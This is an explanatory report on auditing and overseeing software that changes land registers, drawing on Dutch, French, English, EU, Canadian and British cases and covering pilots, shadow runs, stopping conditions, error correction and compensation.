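Two companies were to process about five million sketches in five years, and Kadaster had only an outline of how it would check their work. Adviescollege ICT-toetsing found that Kadaster had not decided how much of the checking the companies would do, that it had not yet hired the extra surveying experts it needed, and that most of the software for the checks had not been written. The Adviescollege saw a considerable chance that production would start before the checks were ready. At an even pace, the companies would process about 250,000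 sketches in the first three months.

Nobody was clearly responsible for the last step, publishing the "reconstruction map". The programme was to deliver the map as an intermediate product but not to publish it, and people within Kadaster had different ideas of where the programme's responsibilities ended.

Kadaster wanted to notify owners before it changed their data. To do this for changes that came from reinterpreting old sketches, it needed the government to amend a decree, the Kadasterbesluit. The board did not expect the amendment before January 2024, so Kadaster could publish the first parts of the map in 2024 at the earliest.

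An accuracy test would not have revealed any of these gaps. Software can place every boundary within 5 centimetres and still cause trouble if the recorded area of thousands of owners' land changes without explanation and they have no clear way to contest it.

### What the board recommended

The board advised Kadaster to start production with a pilot on a sample of sketches representative in age and type of area. The pilot would show how many changes to expect and how large they would be. Kadaster would also use it to test the notices to owners, as far as the law allowed.

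Kadaster would then publish the map in parts, for instance one municipality at a time. The cost-benefit analysis was based on Kadaster publishing nothing until all the sketches were finished at the end of 2027, so publishing in parts would bring some benefits years earlier. It would also limit the damage from a faulty rule, although the board did not make that argument.

Adviescollege ICT-toetsing wanted Kadaster's contracts with the two companies to let it start late, begin with small numbers, and vary the volume for each company and period. This flexibility matters for safety as well as planning. If an authority has promised a supplier a fixed number of sketches a month, it will be expensive to stop when it finds an error.

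For the production phase, the board suggested tracking the gain in accuracy, the share of sketches published, the number of notices and the number of resulting objections. These figures are useful for managing the programme but would not measure how often the new map is wrong, so an auditor should also ask for the rate of gross errors, measured against an independent survey.

### Where the programme stands now

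Production has been under way since 2023, but the statutory evaluation by van der Vlist and de Man gives no error rate or number of changed areas in its passage on the programme. It is unclear whether Kadaster ran the pilot as the board advised, or how much of the new map has reached the public.

Several people told the evaluators that Kadaster takes too long to act on quality audit findings, or never reports back to whoever raised the problem. The cadastre's three-yearly external audit was also a year late in 2022. For every recommendation, an auditor should therefore record who must act, by when, and what evidence will show that they have.

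Kadaster's entry in the Algorithm Register shows how little of this has become public. It lists the map software as "in use" and its risk as "minimal", but the fields for the impact assessment and the considerations behind its use are blank. As of January 2026, the entry had not been updated since June 2024.

Without an assessment, "minimal risk" is hard to defend as a description of the consequences, because the software helps determine boundaries and areas that people use in sales and tax. The term may still be correct as a legal classification, since EU law reserves its strictest category for a list of specific uses.

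According to the entry, the new map also has no legal basis yet. The Kadaster Act lets the agency investigate whether its data are correct and complete, and Article 23 of the decree lets it resurvey land if they are not. Neither covers rebuilding the map from old sketches, so Kadaster wants the government to amend Article 23. The lack of a legal basis is less alarming while the results stay in a separate reconstruction map, because no owner's data change, but it becomes serious when Kadaster wants to publish the results.

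It is uncertain whether the government has closed the gap. In *Wijziging van de Kadasterwet*, a memorandum to parliament, the housing minister, Boekholt-O'Sullivan (2026), explains a bill that would amend the Act. The bill covers automated processing of deeds and the buildings shown on the map. The memorandum also mentions a pending amendment to the decree, but that amendment is meant to stop people from looking up private addresses under a false identity. In its report on obstacles in 2024, Kadaster complained that outdated legislation threatened its continuity and thought the problem was unlikely to be solvable within a year.

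For deeds, too, the law came long after the software. Kadaster and the notaries agreed on their method in 2006 and have used it since 2009. By mid-2023 software could process about 45% of deeds without a clerk, which saves Kadaster the equivalent of 68 full-time jobs. *Wijziging van de Kadasterwet* justifies the new legal basis partly by claiming that automation reduces errors, but it gives no error rate for either software or clerks. The minister also sees no need for a separate evaluation. After more than 15 years of use, Kadaster should be able to supply both error rates, which an auditor would need.

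### The French opinion on Foncier innovant

France's digital directorate (DINUM) reviewed the building detector used by the tax administration (DGFiP) in autumn 2021, when the trial on swimming pools began. The review took four weeks, and the resulting *Avis conforme sur le projet Foncier Innovant* (2021) was favourable, provided that the DGFiP followed its recommendations. It contains no accuracy figure. The DGFiP later reported that more than 60% of detections were false.

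The consulting firm Capgemini was both advising the DGFiP on what it needed and helping to build the software. DINUM saw a strong risk that costs would grow, because an adviser in this position can recommend work that its own colleagues will carry out. It required independent teams to do the acceptance testing and the DGFiP's own staff to sign off the results. This separation also protects accuracy, because a company that tests its own software has a reason to choose easy cases.

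DINUM also asked how the DGFiP would undo a mistake. The project team did not plan to back up the data on the external Google platform that analysed the photographs, because it could reconstruct the data in an acceptable time. DINUM accepted this for the incoming map data, but wanted the output to be traceable so that the DGFiP could reverse it. It also wanted every change to an algorithm, however small, to be identifiable. The documents DINUM had received did not show that either requirement was met.

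A land register needs to record which version of a program made each automated entry. If version 14 assigned pools to the wrong parcels for three weeks, the authority needs a list of every entry that version made. Without version numbers, it would have to recheck all the entries from that period, including those made by people.

The directorate also found that staff preparation was insufficient. The project would change the work of several thousand officials, who would have to reject the false detections, but its training plan covered only the central administration.

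### What audit offices have found

National audit offices have examined government algorithms already in use. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit found that only three of the nine met all its basic requirements. The other six had weaknesses such as poor control over performance, a risk of bias, or inadequate protection against unauthorized access.

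Two of the organizations with several weaknesses had outsourced the development and management of their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. Land authorities can easily end up in the same position, because they often buy both the software and the labour to run it.

In its 2024 report *Focus on AI in central government*, the Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 organizations. The organizations had not assessed the risks of more than half of them, and only about 5% of the systems were in the public register. So Kadaster's entry, though incomplete, is better than what most Dutch agencies publish.

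### Does the EU AI Act cover land registers?

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists these by area of use. The areas include biometrics, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and the administration of justice, but not land registration.

Some land software could still count as high-risk under the Act. The entry on justice covers systems that help a judicial authority interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case. In Germany the land registry offices belong to the local courts, so a program that assesses deeds for them might qualify, though this will be uncertain until a court or regulator decides. Software that only sorts documents probably would not. As for France's search for untaxed buildings, a recital of the Act states that systems meant for the administrative proceedings of tax authorities should not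 count as high-risk law enforcement.

Other land software may not be "AI" under the Act. The definition excludes programs that only carry out rules written by people, which describes Splits and the automated processing of standard deeds fairly well. A faulty rule can do as much harm as a faulty neural network, so an authority should not use this definition to decide what to audit.

Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the system's output, and stop the system. It does not require anyone to measure how many errors the overseers catch, so an authority could satisfy much of Article 14 with a good manual, a training course and a stop button, and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

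These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law, in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. An authority that wants outside rules for its land software will therefore not get them from the AI Act soon, if at all.

### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include cases where national law authorizes the decision and protects the person's interests.

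The Dutch government argues that automated deeds do not fall under this article. According to *Wijziging van de Kadasterwet*, a human always intervenes because the notary enters the intended legal effect. The software then checks that the notary used the approved model text unchanged.

This argument has some force, because the software carries out an instruction and makes no judgement about a person, much as a bank's computer carries out a transfer. But the notary intervenes before the software runs and does not review what it writes. If a faulty rule entered every buyer as the owner of half a house, no person would have approved those entries.

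The argument would not work for the rebuilt map, because no notary enters the new boundaries and the surveyor who drew the sketch may have died decades ago. Kadaster could point to the staff who check deviations, or argue that a line on the Dutch map has no legal effect. The second argument is fairly strong for the line, but weaker for an area that a municipality uses to set a tax bill.

### Impact assessment in Canada, transparency in Britain

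Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making fits land records better than the AI Act does, because its requirements depend on the consequences of a decision rather than on a list of sectors. Before using a system, a federal department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system to one of four levels, and publish the result. The levels reflect how long the effects last and how easily the department can reverse them.

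| Level | Effects | Possible equivalent in a land register |
|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | Wrong house number |
| II | Probably reversible and short-term | Provisional boundary in the wrong place |
| III | Hard to reverse and continuing | Missing easement after a sale |
| IV | Irreversible and permanent | Loss of land to a protected buyer |

At level II and above, the department must have outside experts review the system and must publish the review or a summary. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision. The examples in the right-hand column are not Canadian policy. The directive binds only federal bodies, and the provinces run most Canadian land registers. However, any authority could copy the method.

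The levels would have to apply separately to each kind of update, because a program that both corrects addresses and removes mortgages would otherwise get a single score.

The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires central government departments to publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public or interacts directly with the public. The record covers how the tool works, the data it uses, the checks people make and the risks the department has identified. Departments had published only 33 records by January 2025, according to the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee.

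A department could describe a very inaccurate program completely and honestly and still comply, so publishing a record does not amount to approval. But an auditor can at least use a register to decide where to start. Outsiders know that the Dutch map lacks a legal basis, for example, because Kadaster published that fact.

### An order for the audit

None of these rules is a full audit of software that changes land records, so the sequence here combines them with the tests from earlier sections. Each step should produce evidence that someone outside the project can check. The authority should not move to the next step while the answer in the last column is yes.

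| Step | Evidence | Reason to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal basis | The article that allows each kind of change, with a written legal opinion | Does any change depend on a law that is only planned? |
| 2. Definition of error | A list of error types, each with its reference and tolerance | Do trained checkers often disagree about what is wrong? |
| 3. Independent test | Error rates with upper limits for each group, on records the supplier has not seen | Is any upper limit above the tolerance? |
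| 4. Shadow run | Error rates of software and clerks on the same live cases | Does the software make errors that the clerks never make? |
| 5. Representative pilot | Number and size of changes, by type of area | Is the effect on owners still unknown? |
| 6. Notice and objection | Share of owners who read and understood the letter, and time needed to decide objections | Would objections arrive faster than staff can handle them? |
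| 7. Release by area | Sample results from each area | Are the results from the previous area incomplete? |
| 8. Conditions for stopping | Signed list of triggers, a named person with authority, and a record of a rehearsal | Has nobody tried to reverse a batch? |

Although the conditions for stopping the software take effect last, the authority has to write them before the first release, because any limit proposed once the software is running will look either too strict or conveniently loose.

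### Fixing the definition before the test

What counts as an error can change without any change to the software. The bill described in *Wijziging van de Kadasterwet* would remove building outlines from the cadastral map, so Kadaster would no longer shift boundaries to fit them. Boundaries would become more accurate, but when the cadastral map is displayed together with a map of buildings, part of a house might appear to stand on the neighbour's land.

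The audit should therefore record which rules applied on the day of the test. If the rules change, the authority has to score the old output again or repeat the test.

The definition also has to be clear enough for people to apply consistently. An auditor can check this by having two people independently score the same 500 updates. If they disagree on ten, or 2%, the authority cannot yet use their scores to prove an error rate of 0.1%. It has to clarify the definition or have a third person settle each disagreement.

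### The shadow run

In a shadow run, the software processes real cases as they arrive, but its output does not change the record. Clerks process the same cases as usual without seeing what the software did. This tests the software on the current mix of deeds.

Here is an invented example with 20,000 updates. The software and the clerks agree on 19,700 of them and differ on 300. Experts then compare the 300 with the original documents:

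| | Updates |
|---|---|
| Only the software was wrong | 120 |
| Only the clerk was wrong | 150 |
| Both were wrong in different ways | 30 |

They also check a random tenth of the updates on which the software and the clerks agreed, and find two errors in 1,970. This suggests about 20 shared errors among all 19,700, which brings the totals to about 170 errors for the software (0.85%) and about 200 for the clerks (1%).

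The experts also need to sort the errors by type. If 15 of the software's 170 errors named the wrong owner and none of the clerks' errors did, the software would probably do more harm than the clerks, even though it made fewer errors.

A shadow run can miss errors caused by earlier errors, because the software's output never enters the record and each new case starts from data that the clerks have maintained. If the software gives a parcel the wrong number on Monday, the clerk's correct number is in the record when somebody sells the parcel on Thursday. In live use, the wrong number would be in the record and could cause a second error when the sale is processed. The authority can test for this by letting the software update a separate copy of the register for several months, then comparing the copy with the original.

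The run should also last long enough to include rare cases, such as divided inheritances. If it does not, the authority should leave those cases to the clerks.

Kadaster cannot compare the software with people in this way, because no clerk is redrawing the Dutch map in parallel. But its reconstruction map is already a separate copy. According to Adviescollege ICT-toetsing, Kadaster has about half a million field sketches made since 2009, mostly with GPS. It could leave some of these out when it calculates the map, then measure how far the calculated points lie from the GPS positions. This comparison would be independent of the old tape measurements, although the places would not be a random sample, because surveyors go where people divide land.

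### From a pilot to a number of letters

Unlike an accuracy test, a pilot shows how much will change, whether or not the changes are right. If a parcel's recorded area goes from 600 square metres to 612, the new figure may well be more accurate, but the owner will still want an explanation.

In this invented municipality, the authority sends a notice whenever the area changes by more than a set limit. It draws 400 parcels from each type of area:

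| Type of area | Parcels | Changed in the sample of 400 | Expected notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old town centre | 5,000 | 100 | 1,250 |
| Newer suburbs | 20,000 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Countryside | 5,000 | 160 | 2,000 |
| Total | 30,000 | 280 of 1,200 | 4,250 |

With each type of area weighted by its number of parcels, about 14% of owners would get a letter. A pilot in the suburbs alone would have given an estimate of 5%, or 1,500 letters.

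If 3% of recipients object, this municipality produces about 130 objections. Kadaster received 3,063 objections of all kinds in 2024 and handled 85.3% of them within the six-week limit, according to van der Vlist and de Man. About 24 such municipalities would double the number of objections it receives. The authority can use these figures to decide how many areas to release each year and how many people to hire beforehand.

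The municipality should also see the pilot results before owners do. It can then work out how many tax valuations would change and decide whether to correct them immediately or at the next valuation.

### How much a notice can catch

Dutch owners already receive a notice of the result of an update and have six weeks to object. For the rebuilt map, Kadaster wants to inform them before the change. Advance notice is safer because an owner can point out a mistake before a bank or buyer relies on it.

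An authority should measure how well the notices work, just as it measures its reviewers' performance. During the pilot, it could telephone a random sample of recipients and ask whether they opened the letter and compared the data with their own documents. If 30% did both, and half of those would recognize a wrong boundary, recipients would catch about 15% of wrong boundaries. The notices would be useful at that rate, but they could not replace a check by the authority.

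The letter should make an error easy to see. An owner can do little with a list of coordinates, but may notice that a map shows their shed on the neighbour's land. Showing the old and new boundaries on the same map helps, as does giving the change in area and explaining that redrawing the line does not by itself move the legal boundary.

The authority can also learn about its software from objections if it sorts them by cause. Objections about unrelated sketches may reflect isolated errors, but if five come from the same street, they suggest a wrong link or control point. The authority should then check the whole street, including properties whose owners did not reply.

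### Releasing one area at a time

An ordinary area with a recent independent survey is a better place to start than the easiest area, where good results would be weak evidence of how the system will perform in the rest of the country. The authority can use the survey to measure the errors that get through. The next audit could cover an area with old or poor sketches.

The authority should wait for the results before it releases the next area. With a six-week period for objections and another six weeks to decide them, the wait will be at least three months. It can keep processing sketches in the meantime, as long as it does not publish them.

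Releasing a map in parts creates a seam where new boundaries meet old ones. If the new boundaries in one municipality are accurate to within 10 centimetres and the old ones across the border are 80 centimetres out, parcels along the border will overlap or have gaps between them. Moving the new lines to fit the old ones would make the new lines less accurate. The authority could instead publish the seam with a warning and correct it when it releases the neighbouring area. Its overlap checks need an exception for that strip, or they will report hundreds of false errors.

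### Conditions for stopping

The conditions for stopping should be specific enough that anyone can tell whether they have been met. A promise to stop "if serious problems arise" leaves the decision to people who are under pressure to continue. If a rule causes the system to record the wrong owner, one case may be enough reason to stop, because the same rule will produce more.

For common errors, the authority can use a limit on the number found in a sample. Suppose it tolerates an error rate of 0.1% and checks 1,000 updates from every batch. On average, it will find one error in an acceptable batch. The limit then determines how often it stops:

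| True error rate | Chance of stopping at one error | Chance of stopping at four errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 63% | 2% |
| 0.5% | 99% | 73% |
| 1% | over 99.9% | 99% |

Stopping at a single error would halt most acceptable batches, and staff would soon find reasons to ignore the rule. If the authority instead stopped at four errors, it would halt about one acceptable batch in 50. It would also miss about a quarter of batches with an error rate of 0.5%, but it would miss two such batches in a row only 7% of the time.

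The authority might also stop automated updates if the safeguards fail, for example if reviewers catch fewer than 70% of planted errors, if objections take longer to resolve than the law allows, or if a supplier installs an untested version of the system.

The document should name the person who can stop the software without asking the project's manager. It should also state what happens to pending updates, who will do the work by hand, and what evidence would allow a restart. An authority that has dismissed its clerks may have to leave the software running because no one else can do the work, so it has to keep enough trained people to handle at least the urgent cases.

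A rehearsal on a copy of the register tests whether staff can undo the software's changes. The auditor picks one software version and asks the staff to find every entry it made, restore the earlier data and keep the correct changes that people have made since. The evidence is a list of the entries restored and missed, and the hours the work took.

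## Finding, correcting and paying for errors after release

Undoing a batch of updates is much harder on the live register than on a copy, because owners, banks and tax offices may have acted on the wrong entries before anyone discovers them.

### How errors come to light

An owner may notice an error and complain. During a sale, the buyer's lawyer may find that the register still lists a mortgage the seller repaid years ago. A comparison with another register may reveal an owner who doesn't exist, and staff may find other errors by rechecking a random sample of recent entries against the deeds.

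Complaints greatly undercount errors, because most owners don't look at their entry until they sell or borrow. Some errors also favour the owner. If software drops a right of way from a title, the landowner gains, and the neighbour who uses the path has no reason to read the landowner's entry.

Automatic alerts help the few owners who sign up for them. HM Land Registry's *Performance report* (2025) describes an application to transfer a bungalow for £360,000, well below the average for the area. The owners learned of the application through Property Alert, which they had signed up for. They visited the bungalow and found changed locks and a For Sale sign. HM Land Registry cancelled the application at their request.

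Fraud counts, like complaints, include only the cases someone found, so they may understate the true number. HM Land Registry's *The true picture of property fraud in England and Wales* (2025) reports that the agency identified 86 fraudulent applications among more than 4.4 million in 2024–25, or about one in 51,000.

Errors can accumulate quickly. In an invented example, software writes 10,000 updates a day, and a faulty rule drops an easement from 0.5% of them. That makes 50 wrong entries a day, and 1,500 in total if nobody finds the fault for 30 days.

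If 2% of the people affected complain within that month, the authority will receive 30 complaints, or one a day. Kadaster received an average of 46 repair requests a day in 2024, so one more a day would be hard to notice, especially if clerks correct each entry without asking what caused the error.

A daily random check finds the fault much sooner. The number of wrong entries depends on how many updates staff check:

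| Updates checked per day | Days until the chance of finding an error reaches 95% | Wrong entries by then |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 30 | 1,500 |
| 50 | 12 | 600 |
| 200 | 3 | 150 |
| 600 | 1 | 50 |

These figures assume that checkers recognize every wrong entry they see, and that someone asks straight away whether the first error found is a sign of more.

### England's figures for new errors

HM Land Registry has an official indicator for errors in new entries. It aimed to reduce their "frequency and impact" by 5% in 2024–25 and achieved 2%. The target was again 5% in 2025–26, and HM Land Registry reports an improvement of 11.7%.

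The baseline for the first figure is unclear. The target was a reduction compared with 2023–24, but the performance report also states that the agency has no data from before 2024–25, when it began collecting them. Legal Futures' *Land Registry misses targets on tackling errors and productivity* concluded that no comparison with previous years was possible. Perhaps the agency had an internal estimate to compare with.

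If both figures are reductions on the year before, errors fell by about 13% over the two years. An error rate of 1% would have dropped to 0.87%, and a rate of 0.1% to 0.087%. The annual reports don't give the error rate or the weight the indicator assigns to each kind of error, so outsiders can't compare the error rate with a tolerance.

The published figures also don't separate automated entries from manual ones. This matters because software completed 29% of applications to change the register in 2024–25. An overall improvement could hide a decline in the automated part, as these invented rates show:

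| | Share of entries | Error rate, first year | Error rate, second year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 71% | 1.0% | 0.8% |
| Software | 29% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| All entries | 100% | 0.74% | 0.68% |

The agency in this example could report a 7% reduction in errors even though its software made four times as many as before. England's software could equally be far more accurate than its caseworkers, in which case separate figures for the two would strengthen the argument for automation.

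HM Land Registry has also trained many caseworkers and added checks before customers submit applications. Either could have caused the improvement. To find out, it would need to break down the errors by whether a caseworker or software made the entry, and by type of application, since software handles the easier ones.

### Reporting a mistake

In March 2026 HM Land Registry introduced an online form for reporting errors in the register, title plans, copies of documents and searches of its index map. The form asks for the title number and relevant documents at the start, so that staff don't have to write back for them (HM Land Registry, *We're making it easier and quicker to report an error*, 2026). Anyone can use it, though people who don't own the property may have to supply more information.

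The agency aims to correct errors within 20 working days, but allows more time for complicated cases. It then tells the person that it has corrected the error, or explains why it hasn't, and sends an updated copy of anything that changed.

Twenty working days is a reasonable target for correcting a single mistake but far too slow for a faulty rule. The rule in the example would produce another 1,400 wrong entries in those four weeks or so. Staff should therefore check who or what made the entry on the day the error is reported. If software made it, they should search for similar cases before correcting it.

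The agency introduced root-cause analysis of complaints in 2025–26. Applied to error reports, the same method could reveal faults that affect many titles.

### When the registrar can correct the register

Under the *Land Registration Act 2002*, the registrar can correct a mistake in the register without a court order. But HM Land Registry's guide to correction and compensation, *Practice guide 39*, explains that the register contains no mistake if it correctly reflects the deed, even if the deed doesn't match what the parties agreed.

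If a deed transfers plot 14 but software reads it as plot 11, the registrar can correct the register. But if the buyer's lawyer mistakenly wrote "plot 11" in the deed and the software copied it accurately, the registrar has no power to correct the deed. Only a court or, for a smaller range of documents, a tribunal can do that. The buyer would probably have to claim against the lawyer rather than the state. As England relies more on lawyers to confirm the facts, more of the remaining errors may fall outside the state's guarantee.

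Where the register is wrong, the procedure depends on whether the correction would harm a registered owner. If it would, the law calls it rectification, and stricter rules apply. Practice guide 39 gives two examples:

- A title plan shows a curved boundary along a road, although the true boundary is straight. Removing the D-shaped strip is not rectification, because it only shows the general boundary more accurately.
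- A title includes a large garden, most of which an earlier owner had sold as a building plot. If the registered owner occupies the plot, removing it is rectification. If the plot's buyer occupies it, the removal harms nobody and is an ordinary alteration.

In the garden example, the same map error can be easy or hard to correct, depending on who uses the land. The register doesn't show who that is, so a program that corrects such errors in bulk needs a person to find out.

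When someone applies for rectification, the agency normally notifies the owners and lenders the correction would affect. They have until noon on the 15th working day to respond. If someone objects and the objection isn't groundless, the registrar has to wait until the parties agree or the tribunal decides.

An owner in possession of the land has further protection. The registrar can't rectify the title against that owner's wishes unless the owner caused or contributed to the mistake through fraud or carelessness, or it would be unjust to leave the mistake in place. Possession generally means physical possession, but a landlord also counts as in possession if a tenant physically possesses the land.

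An agency's own error does not automatically make it unjust to leave the register uncorrected. A 2020 case, reported by Estates Gazette under the headline *Non-rectification of land register was not unjust*, began when the Land Registry entered a notice against an intermediate lease, recording a tenant's claim for a lease extension.

### After a buyer has relied on the entry

Suppose software updating the English land register removes the wrong mortgage. If the agency notices the next day, it can probably restore the mortgage without much harm. But suppose the owner sells the house three weeks later, before anyone notices, and keeps the money without repaying the loan. The buyer checked the register, saw no mortgage and paid the full price. Restoring the mortgage would make the buyer's home security for the seller's debt.

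Estates Gazette notes that English law protects people who acquire land in reliance on the register. A buyer who has moved in and was not at fault can generally refuse a correction to the register. Practice guide 39 gives an example in which the lender may receive compensation for the unpaid debt. The agency can still file a correct copy of the old entry, but it can't restore everyone to their earlier position.

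In the Netherlands, where the deed outweighs an entry that contradicts it, the lender would have a stronger argument that the mortgage still existed. The authority could correct the record, but the buyer might then own a house with somebody else's debt attached and have to recover the money from the seller.

In practice the contrast is less sharp, because countries without a guarantee may still protect some buyers who relied on the public record. For each kind of entry, a designer has to ask a lawyer when a correction stops being possible and who then bears the loss. If an entry can no longer be corrected as soon as somebody buys the land, the authority could delay new sales that depend on a recent automated entry until it has checked a sample of the updates made on the same day as that entry.

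### Who receives compensation, and how much

England pays its indemnity whether or not the agency corrects the mistake. Victims can claim without proving that the agency was at fault, even if nobody could have avoided the mistake. They get nothing if their own carelessness caused the whole loss, and may get less if it caused part of it. They have six years to go to court from when they knew, or should have known, that they had a claim.

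The limit on compensation for lost land depends on whether the agency corrects the register. In a hypothetical case, two neighbours both claim a strip of land that was worth £20,000 when software assigned it to the wrong one and is worth £50,000 now. If the agency corrects the register, the neighbour who loses the strip can receive up to £50,000. If it leaves the mistake in place, the rightful owner can receive up to £20,000, plus interest. When land prices have risen since the mistake, the compensation for an uncorrected error may be too little to buy comparable land.

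The annual reports break down the payments by cause. The totals below include legal and other costs. The figures for the earlier year come from HM Land Registry's *Appendices* (2025).

| Cause | Claims, 2024–25 | Paid | Claims, 2025–26 | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and forgery | 4 | £399,000 | 5 | £933,000 |
| Errors in or omissions from register entries | 119 | £556,000 | 80 | £910,000 |
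| Extent of the land in a title | 62 | £445,000 | 77 | £361,000 |
| Lost documents and administrative errors | 224 | £125,000 | 252 | £120,000 |
| Errors in filed extracts | 323 | £69,000 | 341 | £83,000 |
| Other | 13 | £30,000 | 20 | £33,000 |
| Total | 745 | £1,624,000 | 775 | £2,442,000 |

A few serious errors account for most of the money paid out. In 2025–26, the five fraud claims cost an average of £187,000, and one forged transfer cost £580,183. Lost documents, administrative errors and filed extracts made up 77% of the claims but only 8% of the amount paid.

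The table does not separate software errors from human ones. The claims also do not measure one year's work, because an error can remain in the register for many years before anyone makes a claim.

It is also unclear whether payments are rising or falling. The unaudited table shows that they rose by half, but the financial review in the 2025–26 report shows that they fell to £1.6 million for 948 claims, from £6.0 million for about 750 claims the year before. The two sets of figures may count claims or costs differently.

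The year's payments of £2.4 million come to about 53 pence for each of the 4.6 million applications received in 2025–26. This probably understates the cost of errors in work done today, because many of the claims have yet to arrive. The agency has set aside £33.7 million for claims not yet made, about 14 times the year's payments. It says it does not know how many unreported errors the register contains.

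Actuaries estimate that sum mainly from past claims, which come largely from separate mistakes and frauds. A faulty program could produce a very different pattern. If it removed 300 mortgages of £150,000 each and the lenders recovered nothing, the claims would come to £45 million, more than the £43.3 million set aside for all claims, including those already reported.

Where the state doesn't guarantee the register, much of the cost of errors may fall on owners, buyers and their insurers. The authority then doesn't have even an incomplete record of that cost, like the one England has, and must ask courts, insurers and notaries about losses.

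### The French housing-tax bills of 2023

A wrong entry can do harm outside the land register even if nobody sells the land. This happened in France when the tax administration, the DGFiP, sent tax bills based on new data about who lived where.

From 2023, France no longer charged housing tax on main homes but kept it on second homes. The tax authority, the DGFiP, therefore needed to know how people used each property. It asked some 34 million owners to declare the occupants through an online service, Gérer mes biens immobiliers ("manage my property"). Many declarations were missing or wrong, and the DGFiP's software calculated bills from the resulting data.

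That autumn, people received housing-tax bills for homes that were not second homes. The bills went to people living in their main home and to landlords whose properties had tenants. Some children also received bills because their parents had listed them as occupants.

The state cancelled about 1.3 billion euros of tax for 2023, according to the Cour des comptes, France's national audit office. The state cancels some tax every year, so the new service did not cause all of these cancellations. The DGFiP cancelled or refunded wrong bills, but many people first had to notice the error and file a claim. Local authorities kept their revenue, and the state bore the cost.

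The ministry said in its defence that the service was new and that many errors came from owners who had declared the wrong information or none at all. That explains the bad data, but the ministry should have expected mistakes when it asked 34 million people to fill in an unfamiliar form. A check for taxpayers under 18 would have stopped the bills to children, and a trial in one department could have revealed many of the other errors before the DGFiP sent bills nationwide.

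Data and ordinary software caused this failure, not the machine learning that the DGFiP uses to find buildings in aerial photographs. But the same thing could happen with a detected building. If an official wrongly accepts a tarpaulin as a pool, removing it from the map won't cancel a tax bill that another program has already sent.

### Storing the source of every entry

To find all the errors with the same cause, an authority has to know how it made each entry. For every update, the system should store:

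- the deed, sketch or photograph it used, in the version it used;
- the versions of the program, the rules and any trained model;
- the value before the change and the value after it;
- the confidence score and the result of each automatic check;
- the person who approved the update, if anyone did; and
- every organization that received the new value.

Selecting updates for review by version number alone leaves too many to check. In the example, the faulty version made 300,000 updates in 30 days, of which 1,500 were wrong. Reviewing all 300,000 by hand, at 4 each, would cost 1.2 million.

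If the authority kept the source documents, it can run the corrected program on all 300,000 and compare the results with the register. If they differ in 1,600 cases, people can check those at a cost of 6,400. Some of the differences will be new mistakes by the corrected program, so staff should check its answers before copying them into the register. Staff also need to check a random sample of the other 298,400, in case both versions make the same error.

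Keeping only the software's reading of a deed would not be enough. If the program had misread "right of way" as "right of may", running new rules on the stored text would repeat the mistake.

### Reversing a batch

Restoring last month's backup would remove the 1,500 errors, but also every correct change since then. The authority has to reverse individual entries, and how it does so depends on what has happened to each title in the meantime. Here is how the example might divide:

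| What happened after the error | Titles | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,380 | Restore the easement with a program |
| An unrelated change, such as a new address | 90 | Restore only the easement and keep the later change |
| A sale or new mortgage | 30 | Have a lawyer decide each case |

The program should add a dated correction and leave the wrong entry in the history. A bank may later have to prove what the register contained on the day it made a loan, and deleting the wrong entry would destroy the evidence.

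Restoring an easement can also harm the owner of the land it crosses. In England such a correction may count as rectification, so correcting some of the first 1,470 titles could require notices, time for objections and perhaps the owner's consent. The authority can prepare all the corrections at once, but it should not let the program apply them until someone has determined which ones need notice.

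While that work goes on, a warning on each affected title can prevent new losses. It should state which part of the entry is in doubt, because a general warning could stop a sale over an error that the buyer doesn't care about.

The reversal is also a batch of automated updates, so it can contain mistakes. Staff should test it on a copy of the register and check a sample of the results before correcting the rest.

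### Limits that halt processing

Checking a sample finds errors after they have entered the register. Counting updates by type can stop some faults within hours if the counts are detailed enough.

In the example, the total stays at 10,000 updates a day, so a limit on the total would never be triggered. But suppose the software normally removes five easements a day and the faulty rule raises that to 55. If the system halts removals at the 15th in one day, it will stop about a quarter of the way through the day's updates, after wrongly removing around 14 easements.

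If normal removals occur independently, they will reach 15 or more in a day, and cause a false alarm, about once in 4,400 days. The authority can set similar limits for changes of owner, changes in area and removals of mortgages, each based on its own normal count.

Some large batches are legitimate. When a bank changes its address, HM Land Registry may have to update every title on which that bank has a mortgage. It received about 170,000 such bulk updates in 2023–24, 386,000 in 2024–25 and 545,000 in 2025–26. A limit based on the previous year would have caused many false alarms. It is better for staff to announce each batch beforehand, stating the expected number of titles and the fields that may change. The software should stop if a change of address alters even one owner's name.

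Counts can't detect every fault. If a rule replaces the right easement with the wrong one, the number of easements stays the same, and only a comparison with the deeds will find the error. The authority therefore needs both the limits and the daily sample.

A halt should also stop the data from spreading. If the software stops writing to the register but another program keeps sending yesterday's entries to the tax office, the errors will still reach people's bills.

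### Correcting the copies

By the time an authority corrects an entry, others may have copied it. HM Land Registry issued about 19.5 million official copies in 2025–26 for a register of more than 27 million titles. If requests were spread evenly, people would have ordered about 45 official copies of the 1,500 wrong titles before anyone found the fault. The real number would probably be higher, because recently changed titles tend to be part of a transaction.

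The authority can send known recipients a correction that identifies the title, the wrong and right values, and the dates between which the register was wrong. A tax office needs these details to recalculate bills, a lender to check its security, and a planning department to find out whether it sent a notice to the wrong neighbour.

Recipients may need the dates of an error as well as the corrected value. A tax office that receives only a new area of 600 square metres, for example, won't know which past bills to recalculate. The authority should ask recipients to confirm what they have corrected, then compare a sample of their records with the register.

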